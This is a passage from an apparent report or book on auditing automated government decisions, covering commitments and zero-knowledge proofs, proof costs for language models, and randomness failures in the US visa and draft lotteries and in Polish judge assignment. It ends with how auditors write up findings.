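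A dishonest operator could publish 50 commitments to 50 different rules and later open whichever one suited it. The published notice should therefore name a single commitment, the decisions it covers and the date it takes effect. When the rule changes, the operator publishes a new commitment and a new date.

An operator can also refuse to open a commitment, destroy the key, or publish a meaningless number that it could never open. Observers will then know that the operator misbehaved, but not what it was hiding. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could punish the operator and assume the worst about the missing file, much as US courts may do when a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence. That may deter a company, but it doesn't tell a refused applicant what the rule was. As a simple precaution, the operator can deposit the file and its key with a court or ombudsman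 on the day it publishes the commitment. The operator then can't lose them later, and the court or ombudsman can check at once that they match the commitment.

### One benefit decision, step by step

A commitment to a rule doesn't show that the operator used it. Kroll and colleagues therefore add commitments to the inputs and outcome of each case, and a zero-knowledge proof that applying the committed rule to those inputs produces that outcome.

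Suppose an agency pays a benefit to people who earn up to 1,000 a month and pass a fraud check whose details are secret. Lena, who earns 940, applies.

| Date | What the agency publishes | Who gets the opening key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | A, a commitment to the program | The ombudsman |
| 10 April, when Lena applies | B, a commitment to her inputs | Lena |
| 20 April, when the agency decides | C, a commitment to the outcome, and a proof | Lena gets the key to C; the proof needs no key |

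Let R be the program, x Lena's inputs and y the outcome, and let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be the three opening keys. The agency proves that it knows values for which

A = H(R, r₁), B = H(x, r₂), C = H(y, r₃) and R(x) = y.

Anyone can check the proof using only A, B and C, without learning anything about the program, Lena's income or the outcome. If the program would have refused her, the agency can't produce a valid proof for an approval. If the decision involved chance, the committed inputs include the random seed.

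Lena can check more than the public can. She opens B to see which income the agency recorded, and C to see whether the program's outcome matches her letter. If a clerk typed 9,400 instead of 940, she will find out. She still can't read the fraud check, but a court could later order the agency to open A and could confirm that the program is the one from 1 March.

### How a proof can hide what it proves

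A system can prove that a calculation is right without showing the calculation, and doing so requires little more than cryptographic commitments. *The Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022), a law article, explains the idea with a puzzle called graph colouring.

Suppose the agency claims to know how to colour every dot in a network red, green or blue so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. To prove it, the agency swaps the three colours at random, for example by turning every red dot blue, every blue dot green and every green dot red. It then publishes a separate commitment to each dot's colour. The checker picks one line, and the agency opens the commitments for the two dots at its ends.

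The checker sees two different colours. Because of the random swap, they could have been any two, so they reveal nothing about the original colouring. The agency and the checker then repeat the process with a new swap and new commitments.

If the agency doesn't have a valid colouring, at least one line must join two dots of the same colour. In a network with E lines, the checker picks such a line with a probability of at least 1/E in each round. The chance that a cheating agency survives k rounds is therefore at most

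(1 − 1/E)^k.

With 100 lines and 2,000 rounds, this is about two in a billion.

Computer scientists can translate equations like the four in Lena's case into a network, so that any solution to the equations gives a way to colour the network, and any valid colouring gives a solution. Practical systems use more efficient translations, but they also combine commitments with random questions. The agency can compute the questions from a fingerprint of its own commitments, so it doesn't need to answer a checker in person. Steering the fingerprint towards easy questions would take an impractical number of attempts. Anyone can check the finished proof, even years later.

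### Checking that everyone got the same rule

If 10,000 people apply, the agency's public log has 10,000 rows, each with its own B, C and proof. An outsider looks up A in the newspaper of 1 March, confirms that the first application arrived later, and runs a checking program on every row using that A. If the agency applied a different program to one applicant, such as the director's cousin, that row will fail the check, and the outsider can detect this without knowing who the applicant is.

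Everyone needs to get A from the same public place. If applicants saw it only in their own letters, the agency could send one value to most people and another to a favoured few, and each group's proofs would still be valid.

A single program can still contain a special case for one applicant number. Publishing A before anyone applies makes this harder, because the agency would have to guess the number. To show that a program ignores gender as promised, Kroll and colleagues suggest that the software compute each decision a second time with the other gender and prove that the results match, which roughly doubles the computation. The agency could also prove that its program never reads the applicant's name or number.

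### What the proofs cost

Joshua Kroll introduced this approach in a 2015 doctoral dissertation at Princeton. Around that time, generating a proof took between a thousand and a million times as much computing as the original calculation. Kroll and colleagues warned in 2017 that their methods could be inefficient for some applications.

For a simple eligibility rule, proving a decision is practical even if it takes a million times as long as computing it. If the program needs a millionth of a second for each decision, each proof would take about a second, and 10,000 proofs would take less than three hours. Handling the commitments inside the proof adds time, but the computing would still cost little compared with the staff who process the applications. Decisions from a tree like the one in Canada's visa triage would also be quick to prove, because each case passes through only a few branches.

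Zero-knowledge proofs faced obstacles besides computing time. Virza (2017), in *On deploying succinct zero-knowledge proofs*, judged their effect on real systems "modest at best", partly because a trusted third party can often meet users' needs at a lower expected cost. An ombudsman who replays past cases is one such third party. The proofs are more attractive when people don't trust the ombudsman, or when nobody has the staff to check every case.

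Language models are much harder, because they perform billions of operations for every token. In the table below, the proving time for GPT-2 comes from *VeriLoRA* (2025), the shorter of the two times for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the other two figures come from *DiFR* (2025). The researchers used different computers, so the comparison is rough.

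| Proof system | Model | Parameters | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 117 million | Under 25 seconds |
| zkLLM | Llama 2 | 7 billion | 388 seconds |
| zkLLM | Llama 2 | 13 billion | 803 seconds, plus 986 for the commitment |
| A general-purpose compiler (Chen and colleagues, 2025) | Llama 2 | 7 billion | 2,646 seconds per token |

zkGPT was 185 to 279 times faster than earlier work, but GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards. Checking a proof is far quicker than making one. For the 7-billion-parameter model, zkLLM's proof takes up 183 kilobytes and a checker needs 2.36 seconds to verify it.

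*DiFR* repeats an estimate that a 2,000-token answer from the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 23 days of commitments and 18 days of proving, and calls such proofs impractical for production. The 23 days are probably avoidable, because a model's weights don't change between tokens and the operator should be able to commit to them once. The 18 days remain an obstacle for any office whose model writes out its reasoning.

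An office that needs only one token per decision, "approve" or "refuse", is in a better position. At 388 seconds each, proofs for 10,000 decisions would take one machine about 45 days. The office could cut that to about 32 hours by committing to all 10,000 cases and letting an auditor pick 300 at random for proof. It couldn't alter the chosen cases, because it would have published their commitments before the auditor chose them. If the auditor found no departures in the 300 cases, a departure rate of up to about 1 percent would still be plausible, as in a replay.

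The office would also have to run a version of the model that does its arithmetic the same way as the proof, usually with whole numbers and fixed rounding. This might make the model slightly less accurate, but it would remove the rounding differences that can prevent an exact replay.

Newer designs reduce the work involved. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so many machines can work at once. For the small models it covers, each layer's proof takes only about 6.9 kilobytes. The verifier checks that the commitment to the weights matches the announced model. A customer who suspects a reseller of substituting a cheaper model could use the same check.

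*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that gives up some certainty for speed. The operator commits to all the intermediate values in the model's calculation, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then opens only those along a path through the network. A checker can verify them in about 12 milliseconds. The method relies on what the paper calls separability, roughly the assumption that a different model's intermediate values would differ enough for spot checks to catch the substitution. The proof is about 3.4 megabytes and reveals some of the model's weights, which an operator may want to keep secret.

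A lender whose announced rule is a training procedure must instead prove that it trained the model as promised. *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) estimates how long such proofs would take for 14 configurations with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers timed individual operations on made-up data and added up the results; they did not time a complete training run. The same configuration ran up to 70 times slower when other users were active on the machine.

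### Trusted hardware

Some processors can produce signed evidence of which program they are running, a feature known as attestation. The chip loads the program into a protected area that the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change, and computes the program's fingerprint. It then signs a statement containing the fingerprint and, if the program supplies them, commitments to its inputs and output. The signing key comes from the chip's manufacturer, whose certificate lets outsiders check the signature.

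The result would look much the same to Lena, with the fingerprint replacing A and the signature replacing the proof. The program runs at close to its normal speed, so attestation is practical even for language models far too large for zero-knowledge proofs.

The weakness of this approach is that everyone has to trust the manufacturer to have designed the chip properly and kept its keys safe. In 2018 researchers showed that an attack called Foreshadow could extract the signing key from the protected area of Intel processors. Anyone with such a key can sign a false statement that a program ran. Manufacturers fix these flaws when they learn of them, but in an audit the party who might cheat is often the operator, who owns the machine and can spend months attacking it in private. The strength of a zero-knowledge proof does not depend on who owns the computer that produced it.

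Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore the better choice for eligibility rules and small models. For a large language model, attestation may be the only practical option. An auditor who relies on it should name the chip and its manufacturer in the report.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the affected algorithms, so it is still unclear whether the weaknesses affect zero-knowledge proofs.

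There is some reason for concern about the security of compact proofs. Many rely on elliptic curves, and some use a technique called pairing. In an advisory quoted in *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026), the US National Security Agency told operators to check their systems for pairing-based cryptography and for any elliptic curves except two large ones. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) infers that the common 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) is less sure. It argues that the agency's preference for the larger curve isn't evidence of a new attack, because earlier guidance already specified that curve. Intel's attestation signatures also use one of the 256-bit curves.

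Commitments made with fingerprint functions look safer. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that their findings don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, one of which is a signature scheme built entirely from such functions. Some zero-knowledge proofs also avoid elliptic curves, and new systems should use these. *Decrypting legal dilemmas* describes ways to make two "plausibly post-quantum" proofs shorter. An operator with older commitments based on elliptic curves should commit to the same files again with a fingerprint function, since anyone who can break the curve may be able to make an old commitment appear to match a different rule.

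### Proposals and working systems

Kroll and colleagues' main example of a public process that could be redesigned in this way is the State Department's diversity visa lottery in the US. In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, other researchers apply the same tools to court-approved surveillance, where a public record could warn the suspect. They propose that judges, police and companies each publish commitments to their actions, prove that they behaved consistently, and jointly compute statistics without revealing individual cases. Keeping separate records gives this system an advantage over a benefit agency's log, because a police officer who collected more data than the judge had authorised would need the company's help to hide it.

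*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a system in which even the rules for access to encrypted data can be secret. The public can check that the records comply with the secret rules, and officials can't back-date an entry. Fuller, whose principles of law include publicity, would have objected to the rules being secret, even with proof that officials obeyed them.

Several Swiss cantons have used Swiss Post's internet voting system, which generates zero-knowledge proofs that its servers shuffled and decrypted the ballots without altering any. Auditors check the proofs with separate software. Vote counting suits this method unusually well because the rule is short and public, only the votes are secret, and the losing side has a strong reason to check. A welfare agency applies a longer rule to messier inputs, and refused applicants seldom have experts working for them.

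### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof covers the calculation from the committed inputs to the committed outcome, but several of the failures in earlier sections happened outside that calculation.

| Failure | Would commitments and proofs have revealed it? |
|---|---|
| California counties ran uncertified voting software | Yes, if the state had published a commitment to the certified version |
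| New York's medical examiner changed its DNA program after approval | They would have revealed the change, but not what it did |
| South Africa's grant agency used outdated databases | No, because the program processed the wrong data correctly |
| Australia cancelled payments without the required judgement | No, because the software applied the same unlawful rule to everyone |
| A director settled cases by telephone | No, because those cases never reached the log |

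False inputs are the most common of these problems in benefit systems. Lena can open B and see a mistake, but she can't correct it if the appeal process doesn't accept new evidence, as in South Africa. Her employer could digitally sign her payslip, and the agency could include a check of the signature in its proof. The agency then couldn't invent her income, but her employer still could. A correctly signed payslip may also be out of date.

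An agency can also leave an applicant out of the log. If it gives Lena a signed receipt containing B on the day she applies, she can look for her row and, if it is missing, use the receipt to prove the omission. Invented applicants are harder to find, because a commitment to a fictitious person's data looks like any other and there is no real applicant to complain. An official who collects benefits under made-up names could have a valid proof for every payment. To catch this, an auditor has to open a random sample of rows and find the people in them.

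No proof can show that the committed rule is the lawful one. If the Australian agencies had committed to their software in April 2022, all 985 cancellations could have come with valid proofs. The commitment would have preserved the program as evidence, but someone would still have had to compare it with the amended statute. Auditors therefore need a traceability table whether or not the system produces proofs.

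The proof software needs its own review. A programmer has to translate the rule into equations, and leaving one out can allow a valid proof of a false result. Some compact proof systems also begin with a setup that uses secret random numbers. Anyone who keeps a copy of those numbers can forge proofs, so the operator shouldn't run the setup alone.

Staff can also override the program after the agency has published C. Lena will notice if C opens to "approve" but her letter is a refusal. But if C opens to "refuse" and a clerk pays the applicant anyway, the applicant has no reason to report it. The agency can prevent this by programming its payment system to reject any payment without a matching approval and a valid proof. Legitimate overrides must then also go through the committed rule, for example as an input that a supervisor signs, which leaves a record of each one.

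## Checking lotteries and other random selections

Some announced rules leave part of the decision to chance. Tax agencies inspect some returns at random so that nobody can be sure of escaping inspection, and governments hold lotteries when they have fewer places than qualified applicants. An auditor can't determine who should have won a lottery without knowing the seed, which is the part of the calculation an operator can most easily manipulate.

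### Why one result proves so little

A fair draw can produce any possible result, however odd it looks. Many people would suspect fraud if the winning lottery numbers were 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, but Kroll and colleagues point out that this result is as likely as any other.

*How Does a Statistician Raise an Army?* (Johnson, Dawes and Conley, 2019) quotes testimony that the statistician John Tukey drafted for the US Senate in 1970: "Randomness does not lie in the appearance of a single result". Tukey meant that a process is random because of the probabilities of its possible results, which people can know only by understanding the process.

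A draw with thousands of winners gives an auditor more evidence, because a fault in the process often leaves a pattern among the winners.

### The diversity visa lottery for 2012

Each year the US State Department offers 50,000 immigrant visas to people from countries that have sent few immigrants to the United States. Federal law requires it to distribute them "strictly in a random order". The federal appeals court judgment in *Smirnov v. Clinton* (D.C. Cir. 2012) describes the three steps in the department's regulations. The department numbers the entries from each region, largely in the order they arrive. A computer then puts each region's numbers into a random order, "using standard computer software for that purpose". Finally, the department takes as many entries as it needs from the top of each list. It selects 100,000 people, who can then apply for the 50,000 visas.

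For the 2012 diversity visa lottery, the State Department accepted entries from 5 October to 3 November 2010 and received nearly 15 million. *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011), a memorandum from the department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, explains what went wrong next. For years the department's computing office had used a commercial statistics program to put the entries in random order. In November 2010 its managers decided to replace that program with one written by a contractor.

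The new program didn't randomise anything. It selected entries in the order in which the database had stored them, so 98 percent of the winners had applied on the first two days. The other 2 percent applied later but won because the database had stored their entries among the earlier ones. When entries arrived very quickly, the database put some of them in a distant part of the disk and left temporary gaps, which it later filled with newer entries.

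The contractor had tested only whether each region had the right limit and whether the total number of winners was correct. A selection made in order of arrival would pass both tests. The same company wrote, tested and ran the program. The computing office had its own independent testing team but didn't involve it, and senior staff in the Visa Office learned of the new program only after it had failed. A second contractor was preparing to run the old program because nobody told it about the replacement until shortly before the draw.

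The department posted the results on 1 May 2011. Entrants soon complained that almost all the winners had applied on the same two days, and on 5 May the department closed the website. By then about 1.9 million people had looked up their results, and about 22,000 of them had read that they had won, according to CBS News' *Computer glitch forces redo of U.S. visa lottery*. On 13 May the department voided the results, saying that over 90 percent of the winners had applied in the first two days. It held a new draw from the same entries and published the results on 15 July.

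Ilya Smirnov sued on behalf of the 22,000, most of whom did not win the second time. He argued that the department's explanation couldn't be right because, by his estimate, some regions should have filled their quotas with entries from 5 October, yet some of their winners had applied on 6 October. The D.C. Circuit called this little more than guesswork and noted that the gaps on the disk could account for those winners anyway.

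Smirnov also argued that the department's carelessness should prevent it from going back on its word. The court replied that this argument required deliberate misconduct, and the department had at most been negligent. Restoring the first winners would have been at least as unfair to the winners of the second draw as canceling the first draw was to the first winners. In July 2012 the court upheld the dismissal of the lawsuit because the first draw had broken the regulation that required a random order.

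The department had broken a second announced rule, since it had guaranteed everyone in a region an equal chance regardless of when they applied. It may also have broken the requirement to use "standard computer software", which describes the old commercial program much better than the new one, but the court didn't need to decide whether it had.

The judges relied on sworn statements by Kirit Amin, the former director of the computing office. Those statements were enough to decide whether the department had acted reasonably, but a regularity auditor would also want to run the program. The State Department Office of Inspector General made four management recommendations, such as putting one directorate in charge and writing a plan for the next lottery. They were sensible, but none would let an outsider check a draw.

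### A test with twenty winners

A very small test would have caught the fault. As an illustration, suppose that entries arrive evenly over the 30 days. The first two days then supply 1 in 15 of the entries, and a fair draw should take about 1 in 15 of its winners from them. If an auditor picks 20 winners at random, the probability that exactly 18 of them applied on the first two days is

190 × (1/15)^18 × (14/15)^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^−19,

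where 190 is the number of ways to choose 18 people out of 20. Including the chances of 19 and 20 barely changes the figure, so the probability of 18 or more is about one in 10^19. In the actual draw, where 98 percent of the winners came from those two days, about 99 percent of such samples would have contained 18 or more.

Entries don't arrive evenly, and many people may have applied on the first day. Even if half the entries had come in on the first two days, a fair draw would produce 18 or more from those days in only about one in 5,000 samples. The auditor should use the actual daily totals, which the department had.

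An even easier test is to run the program twice on the same entries with different seeds. If every region had the same odds, two honest draws of 100,000 winners from 14.7 million entries would have only about

100,000 × 100,000 / 14,700,000 ≈ 680

winners in common. The faulty program would have chosen the same 100,000 people both times.

The auditor should decide which patterns to test before seeing the winners. Useful patterns to test in a lottery include the entry date, the entry number, the alphabetical position of the surname and the number of winners from the same family. The 2012 program failed the family test as well, probably because relatives had applied together. A fair draw will occasionally fail a test by chance, so a single failure is weaker evidence of a problem when the auditor runs many tests.

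### The 1969 draft lottery

Physical draws can fail in much the same way. On 1 December 1969, US officials drew birthdays from a glass bowl on live television to decide the order in which they would call young men for military service during the Vietnam War. They called men born on the first date drawn, 14 September, before anyone else.

The officials had put each of the 366 dates in a capsule and loaded the capsules into a box one month at a time. After adding each month, they pushed its capsules into the earlier ones with a cardboard divider, so they mixed January's capsules eleven times and December's only once. They shook the box, carried it up and down three flights of stairs, and poured the capsules into the bowl without stirring. The people drawing mostly took capsules from the top.

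In a fair draw, the expected average position of each month's dates would have been 183.5. The actual averages fell from 201 for January to 122 for December, so men born late in the year were more likely to be called up. *Nonrandom Risk* (Starr, 1997) shows that the bias is almost impossible to see in a plot of all 366 dates. It becomes clear when the dates are grouped. Of the 183 dates drawn first, 109 were in the second half of the year. The chance of a split at least that uneven in a fair draw is less than 1 in 2,000.

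The officials also drew the letters of the alphabet that day, to rank men who shared a birthday. Only three of the first thirteen letters drawn came from the first half of the alphabet. In a fair draw, a split at least that lopsided in either direction has a probability of about 1 in 60. This result is much harder to interpret, because it may reflect poor mixing or may be one of the many odd patterns that people can find in any fair draw if they look.

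The government had made a similar mistake in the 1940 draft lottery, which Fienberg (1971) describes in *Randomization and Social Affairs*. Officials poured 9,000 numbered capsules into a bowl in batches of about a hundred and stirred them with a paddle that witnesses said was too short. None of the numbers between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws. The probability of that in a fair draw is less than one in 10^41.

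Two defendants later challenged the 1969 lottery in court, arguing that officials hadn't mixed the capsules enough, but they lost. In *United States of America v. Nathan Charles Kotrlik* (1972), the Ninth Circuit agreed with the trial judge that the draw was random in the ordinary English sense, because there was "no plan, purpose or pattern in the drawing of the numbers". The averages do show a pattern, though nobody planned it.

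The two appeals courts faced different questions, since the government was defending the draft result but had cancelled the visa result. Still, an auditor has to decide whether "random" in the announced rule means that nobody chose the outcome or that everyone had the same chance. The 1969 draw arguably met the first standard but clearly failed the second. The second standard applied to the visa lottery because the department had guaranteed an equal chance.

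Tukey and five other statisticians advised the government on the next draft lottery, in 1970. This time officials used tables of random numbers to set the loading order of the capsules, and put dates in one rotating cylinder and call-up numbers in another. They tested the cylinders with black and white capsules to see how long mixing took, then turned the cylinders for an hour before the draw. Starr found no sign of bias in the result.

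### Draws that pass every test

A dishonest operator can produce results that no test of this kind will catch by rerunning an honest program in secret until a friend wins. If the friend has a 1 in 300 chance in each run, which is roughly the number of visas per entry in 2012, the chance of winning at least once in 1,000 runs is

1 − (299/300)^1000 ≈ 0.96.

Apart from the friend's name, the published list is a random draw, so the winners' dates, regions and surnames will look as they should.

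An auditor might catch an operator who reruns the draw to help many friends. Before seeing the results, the auditor could list 600 relatives of the operator's staff. If each had a 1 in 300 chance, about two should win, and nine or more would win only about once in 4,200 fair draws. But if the operator helps just one person, the auditor has to find evidence of the extra runs.

An insider can also rig only a few of the draws. Eddie Tipton was the security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which built the machines that several US state lotteries used to generate winning numbers. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *State of Wisconsin v. Eddie R. Tipton* (2016), a criminal complaint, alleges that Tipton altered a file in Wisconsin's machines. The file controlled the draw only on the 147th, 327th or 363rd day of the year, and only if that day was a Wednesday or Saturday and the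 draw was after 8 p.m. It then computed the seeds from facts such as the machine's name and the range of numbers in the game. Someone who knew the method could work out a short list of possible results in advance.

Wisconsin drew these numbers twice a week, so the file could affect at most three of about 104 draws a year. The results of those draws looked ordinary too. On 29 December 2007, the winning numbers were 7, 10, 35, 38, 45 and 49. Tipton's friend Robert Rhodes had bought a ticket with those numbers, and the state paid out $783,257.72 after tax.

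Investigators found the altered file years later by comparing it with the one the association would have submitted for outside verification. They then recreated the conditions of four suspicious draws on the original machines and got the same winning numbers each time. A successful replay normally counts in an operator's favour, but here it helped prove the fraud, because nobody should have been able to reproduce those numbers from the date and the machine's settings.

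Rhodes told investigators that, according to Tipton, the altered file had the same size and checksum as the real one. A checksum is a short value that programmers use to detect accidental errors, and a skilled person can often make a different file with the same checksum. If the story is true, it is a good reason to compare cryptographic fingerprints rather than checksums.

Tipton was caught through a ticket claim rather than a statistical test. Iowa's lottery officials became suspicious when people tried to claim a 2010 Hot Lotto jackpot without saying who had bought the ticket. A jury convicted him in 2015, but Iowa's Supreme Court threw out that conviction because the time limit for bringing charges had passed (Laird, 2017, *Supreme Court's lottery ruling a lesson for Iowa law enforcement*). The Gazette reported that Tipton later admitted in court that he had tampered with the number generators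 so that others could claim jackpots in Colorado, Oklahoma, Wisconsin and Kansas.

### Choosing a seed that nobody controls

A fair draw needs a seed that the operator couldn't predict, choose or replace. The usual safeguards each deal with part of the problem.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded seed | A draw that nobody can repeat | The operator tried many seeds and recorded the best one |
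| Public ceremony | Secret reruns | Weighted dice or badly mixed balls |
| Randomness beacon | The operator choosing the seed | Whoever runs the beacon may know or control its values |
| Several sources combined | Control by any one source | The last contributor sees the other values and picks a suitable one |
| Fixed order of cases | Rearranging cases to suit the random numbers | Someone adds or removes cases before fixing the order |

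Officials can produce a seed in public by rolling dice or drawing table tennis balls from a machine. Kroll and colleagues warn that someone could chill certain balls in a freezer and then pick out the cold ones.

A randomness beacon is a service that publishes new random values on a regular schedule. *Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025) lists two main requirements: outsiders must be unable to predict a value before its publication, and the beacon must not have generated it long in advance. The best-known beacon belongs to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and uses measurements of quantum effects. Some people distrust it because the institute once approved a random number generator in which the National Security Agency had very likely placed a backdoor.

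An operator must announce exactly which beacon value it will use. Some beacons publish a value every three seconds, or 1,000 values in 50 minutes. If the rule says only that the seed will come from the beacon "on Friday afternoon", the operator can wait 50 minutes, secretly run the draw with each of the 1,000 values, and choose one that favors a friend.

Combining several sources reduces the need to trust any of them. Tukey explained the idea with two people who each toss a coin and let the result depend on whether the coins match. Suppose one person's coin lands heads with probability a, which may be anything from 0 to 1, while the other person's coin is fair. The probability of a match is

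a × 1/2 + (1 − a) × 1/2 = 1/2,

so one fair coin is enough, even if the other has two heads. Seeds work the same way. If three parties each choose a whole number from 0 to N − 1, the operator can add the numbers, divide by N and use the remainder as the seed:

s = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃) mod N.

Every seed is then equally likely as long as at least one of the three numbers is random and independent of the others.

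The operator must choose s₃ independently of the other two numbers, because if it sees them first, it can produce any seed it likes. It should therefore publish a commitment to s₃ before seeing them. The rule also has to specify what happens if the operator then refuses to reveal s₃, since otherwise the operator could abandon any draw it didn't like.

*Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (2019) proposes using a public program to combine beacons automatically, and describes how different lotteries face different attacks. A gambler wants one particular result, but someone who has tampered with votes at a few polling stations only needs the audit draw to pick other stations, so almost any influence over the seed would be enough.

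### Drawing the auditor's own sample

The same precautions apply when an operator selects the cases that an auditor will examine. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) presents a procedure for this. The operator commits to every case on its list and registers the commitment with several independent servers. A beacon value generated a few seconds later determines which cases the operator must reveal. If the operator can't produce all of them, it fails the audit.

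An operator could still make several slightly different commitments, for example by changing the order of the cases, and show the auditor only the one with the most flattering sample. Suppose 10 of 1,000 cases are bad and the auditor sees 100. The sample misses all the bad cases with probability 0.35. If the operator secretly makes five attempts, the chance that at least one sample misses them all is

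1 − (1 − 0.35)^5 ≈ 0.88.

To stop this, the auditor and the operator agree in advance on a unique name for the audit. The servers accept only one commitment under that name, and the auditor asks them directly which one they hold. As long as at least one of the required servers is honest, the operator can't claim that a bad draw never happened. However, a real technical failure at one server can also cause the audit to fail.

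A group called the League of Entropy runs the beacon that Karamuk and colleagues use. No member can control it alone, but it relies on pairing-based cryptography, which the weaknesses announced in 2026 may affect. It would therefore be wise to combine the beacon with another source. The procedure also can't show that the operator started with a complete list.

### Redesigning the visa lottery

The US visa lottery needs a draw that even people who didn't enter can check. According to Kroll and colleagues, some people suspect the government of choosing the winners rather than drawing them at random, and winners may face reprisals at home from people who think the visa was a reward for helping American agencies.

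Publishing the program wouldn't show whether the draw was fair, because the program appears to take its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so running it again gives different winners. The department can't publish the entries, because many applicants don't want anyone to know that they applied. It could publish anonymous entry numbers instead, but then it could draw the winning numbers first and assign them to favoured people afterwards.

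Kroll and colleagues propose a different sequence:

1. Long before the draw, the department publishes a commitment to its program in the Federal Register. An oversight body checks that the program follows the statute.
2. The department publishes a commitment to every entry.
3. It creates the seed in public. The seed could combine a value from a ceremony or from independent organisations with a number that the department had committed to earlier. Applicants could also contribute, for example by typing in a short number when they apply.
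4. The department runs the draw and publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed program, applied to the committed entries, gave the announced result.

The order of the steps matters because if the department could add an entry after learning the seed, it could try different versions of a friend's application until one won.

The design would prevent secret reruns and late changes, but the proof alone wouldn't have revealed the 2012 error. The faulty program would have produced a valid proof that it had selected people in order of arrival. To find the error, the oversight body would have had to notice that changing the seed didn't change the winners.

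Invented entries would also pass the proofs, as they would in a benefit system. The department could commit to applications from people who don't exist and, if one of them won, give the place to anyone it liked. Adding 147,000 invented entries to 14.7 million real ones would win about 990 of the 100,000 places. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that excluding such entries is technically difficult and refer to methods from secure electronic voting. As a partial defence, each commitment could cover the applicant's photograph and date of birth, so that the department can't give the place to a different person later.

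The department could also let applicants check their own results without a zero-knowledge proof, by adapting a method that Karamuk and colleagues use to select samples. Each applicant receives an entry code before the department creates the seed. A standard function then turns the seed and the code into a number, and the applicants with the lowest numbers in each region win. After the draw, the department publishes the seed and each region's cutoff. Anyone rejected with a number below their region's cutoff can prove the error.

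### Drawing judges

Some countries assign court cases to judges at random so that nobody can choose a friendly one. Poland's justice ministry has run a computer system called SLPS for this since January 2018. Journalists reported that it had repeatedly given the same judge politically sensitive cases involving the same person.

If one person's three cases all go to the same judge, that alone is weak evidence that someone steered them. In a court with 20 equally loaded judges, the probability of this happening by chance is (1/20)^2, or 1 in 400, so it would happen to about five of every 2,000 people with three cases each. But an official who steered three cases out of thousands would leave the overall figures looking normal, so the auditor needs to examine how the draw works.

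The Moje Państwo Foundation's *Algorithm of the System of Random Allocation of Cases finally disclosed!* (2021) describes the group's four-year lawsuit to see the algorithm. Poland's Supreme Administrative Court ruled that a step-by-step description of the algorithm was public information, and the ministry published 46 pages. Mazur notes in *Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as Public Information* that the judgment didn't cover the source code.

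Jan Żankowski, an engineer who reviewed the document for the foundation, said someone could program the method from it. But without the list of judges, their workload settings and the source of the random numbers, outsiders couldn't tell whether the ministry was running that method or repeating draws until it liked the result. Żankowski suggested taking the seed from public data such as the national lottery or share prices. The document also mentioned a control labelled "Exclude from the draw", without saying who could use it or under what rules. An auditor should ask for the control's complete history and a log of every draw for each case.

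In an earlier case, a Polish court refused to disclose the algorithm partly because outsiders might use it to interfere with the draws, according to Sieć Obywatelska's *Mysterious random judge allocation algorithm*. That is a poor reason for secrecy if the seed is unpredictable, because knowing the algorithm then doesn't help anyone predict which judge will get a case. If outsiders could make that prediction, the draw needs a better seed. *A Fair, Traceable, Auditable and Participatory Randomization Tool for Legal Systems* (2020) reports that Brazil's Supreme Court also refused requests for details of the program that assigns its cases, even though the law requires the draw to be public.

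In October 2025 Poland's justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, citing IT specialists, said that one person in the ministry had been able to determine who got which case (quoted in 300Polityka's *Żurek*, 2025). The allegation is serious, but the logs would be better evidence than his statement. Żurek had just signed an ordinance that kept the random draw for only one judge on a three-judge panel. Court officials would choose the other two, according to the Brussels Signal's *Polish Government ends random selection of judges for court cases* (2025). Żurek said the officials would follow a clear procedure.

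Under the new rule, the officials choose two of the three judges, enough to outvote the one drawn at random. Hand-picking two judges would have broken a rule that drew all three at random, but the ordinance allows it. An auditor checking panels formed after the change would need the record of the draw and the procedure each court adopted for choosing the other two judges.

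## Reporting the findings and what follows in law

An audit of a court's case assignments or an agency's refusals is useful only if its readers can act on it. For each fault, the auditor should state the announced rule, the departure from it, the cause, how many people it affected, whether they gained or lost, and what the operator should do about it.

### What a finding contains

In an invented example, an agency pays a benefit to people who earn up to 1,000 a month. An auditor replays 400 of its 50,000 decisions, picked at random, and finds that the agency wrongly refused nine people. The best estimate of the total is

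9 / 400 × 50,000 = 1,125 wrongful refusals,

although with so small a sample the true number could be anywhere between about 500 and 2,100. The auditor then notices that all nine people earned exactly 1,000, and finds a line in the code that tests for "less than 1,000". A search of all 50,000 files for the same situation can now replace the estimate with a count.

| Part of the finding | What the auditor writes |
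|---|---|
| Announced rule | Section 4 of the benefit policy, in force since 1 January: the agency pays people who earn up to 1,000 a month |
| Departure | The system refused people who earned exactly 1,000 and met every other condition |
| Cause | Version 6 of the program tests for "less than 1,000" |
| Number affected | 1,040 people, from a search of all 50,000 decisions; other causes may have affected up to about 375 more |
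| Direction | All 1,040 lost money they were entitled to |
| Remedy | Correct the line, decide the 1,040 cases again and pay what the agency owes |

The figure of 375 comes from the sample. None of the 400 replayed cases was a wrongful refusal with a different cause, so the rate of such refusals could still plausibly be as high as about 3 / 400, or 0.75 percent. If the sample also contained three people whom a clerk had approved against the policy, their cases would belong in a separate finding, because the cause was different and these people gained from the error.

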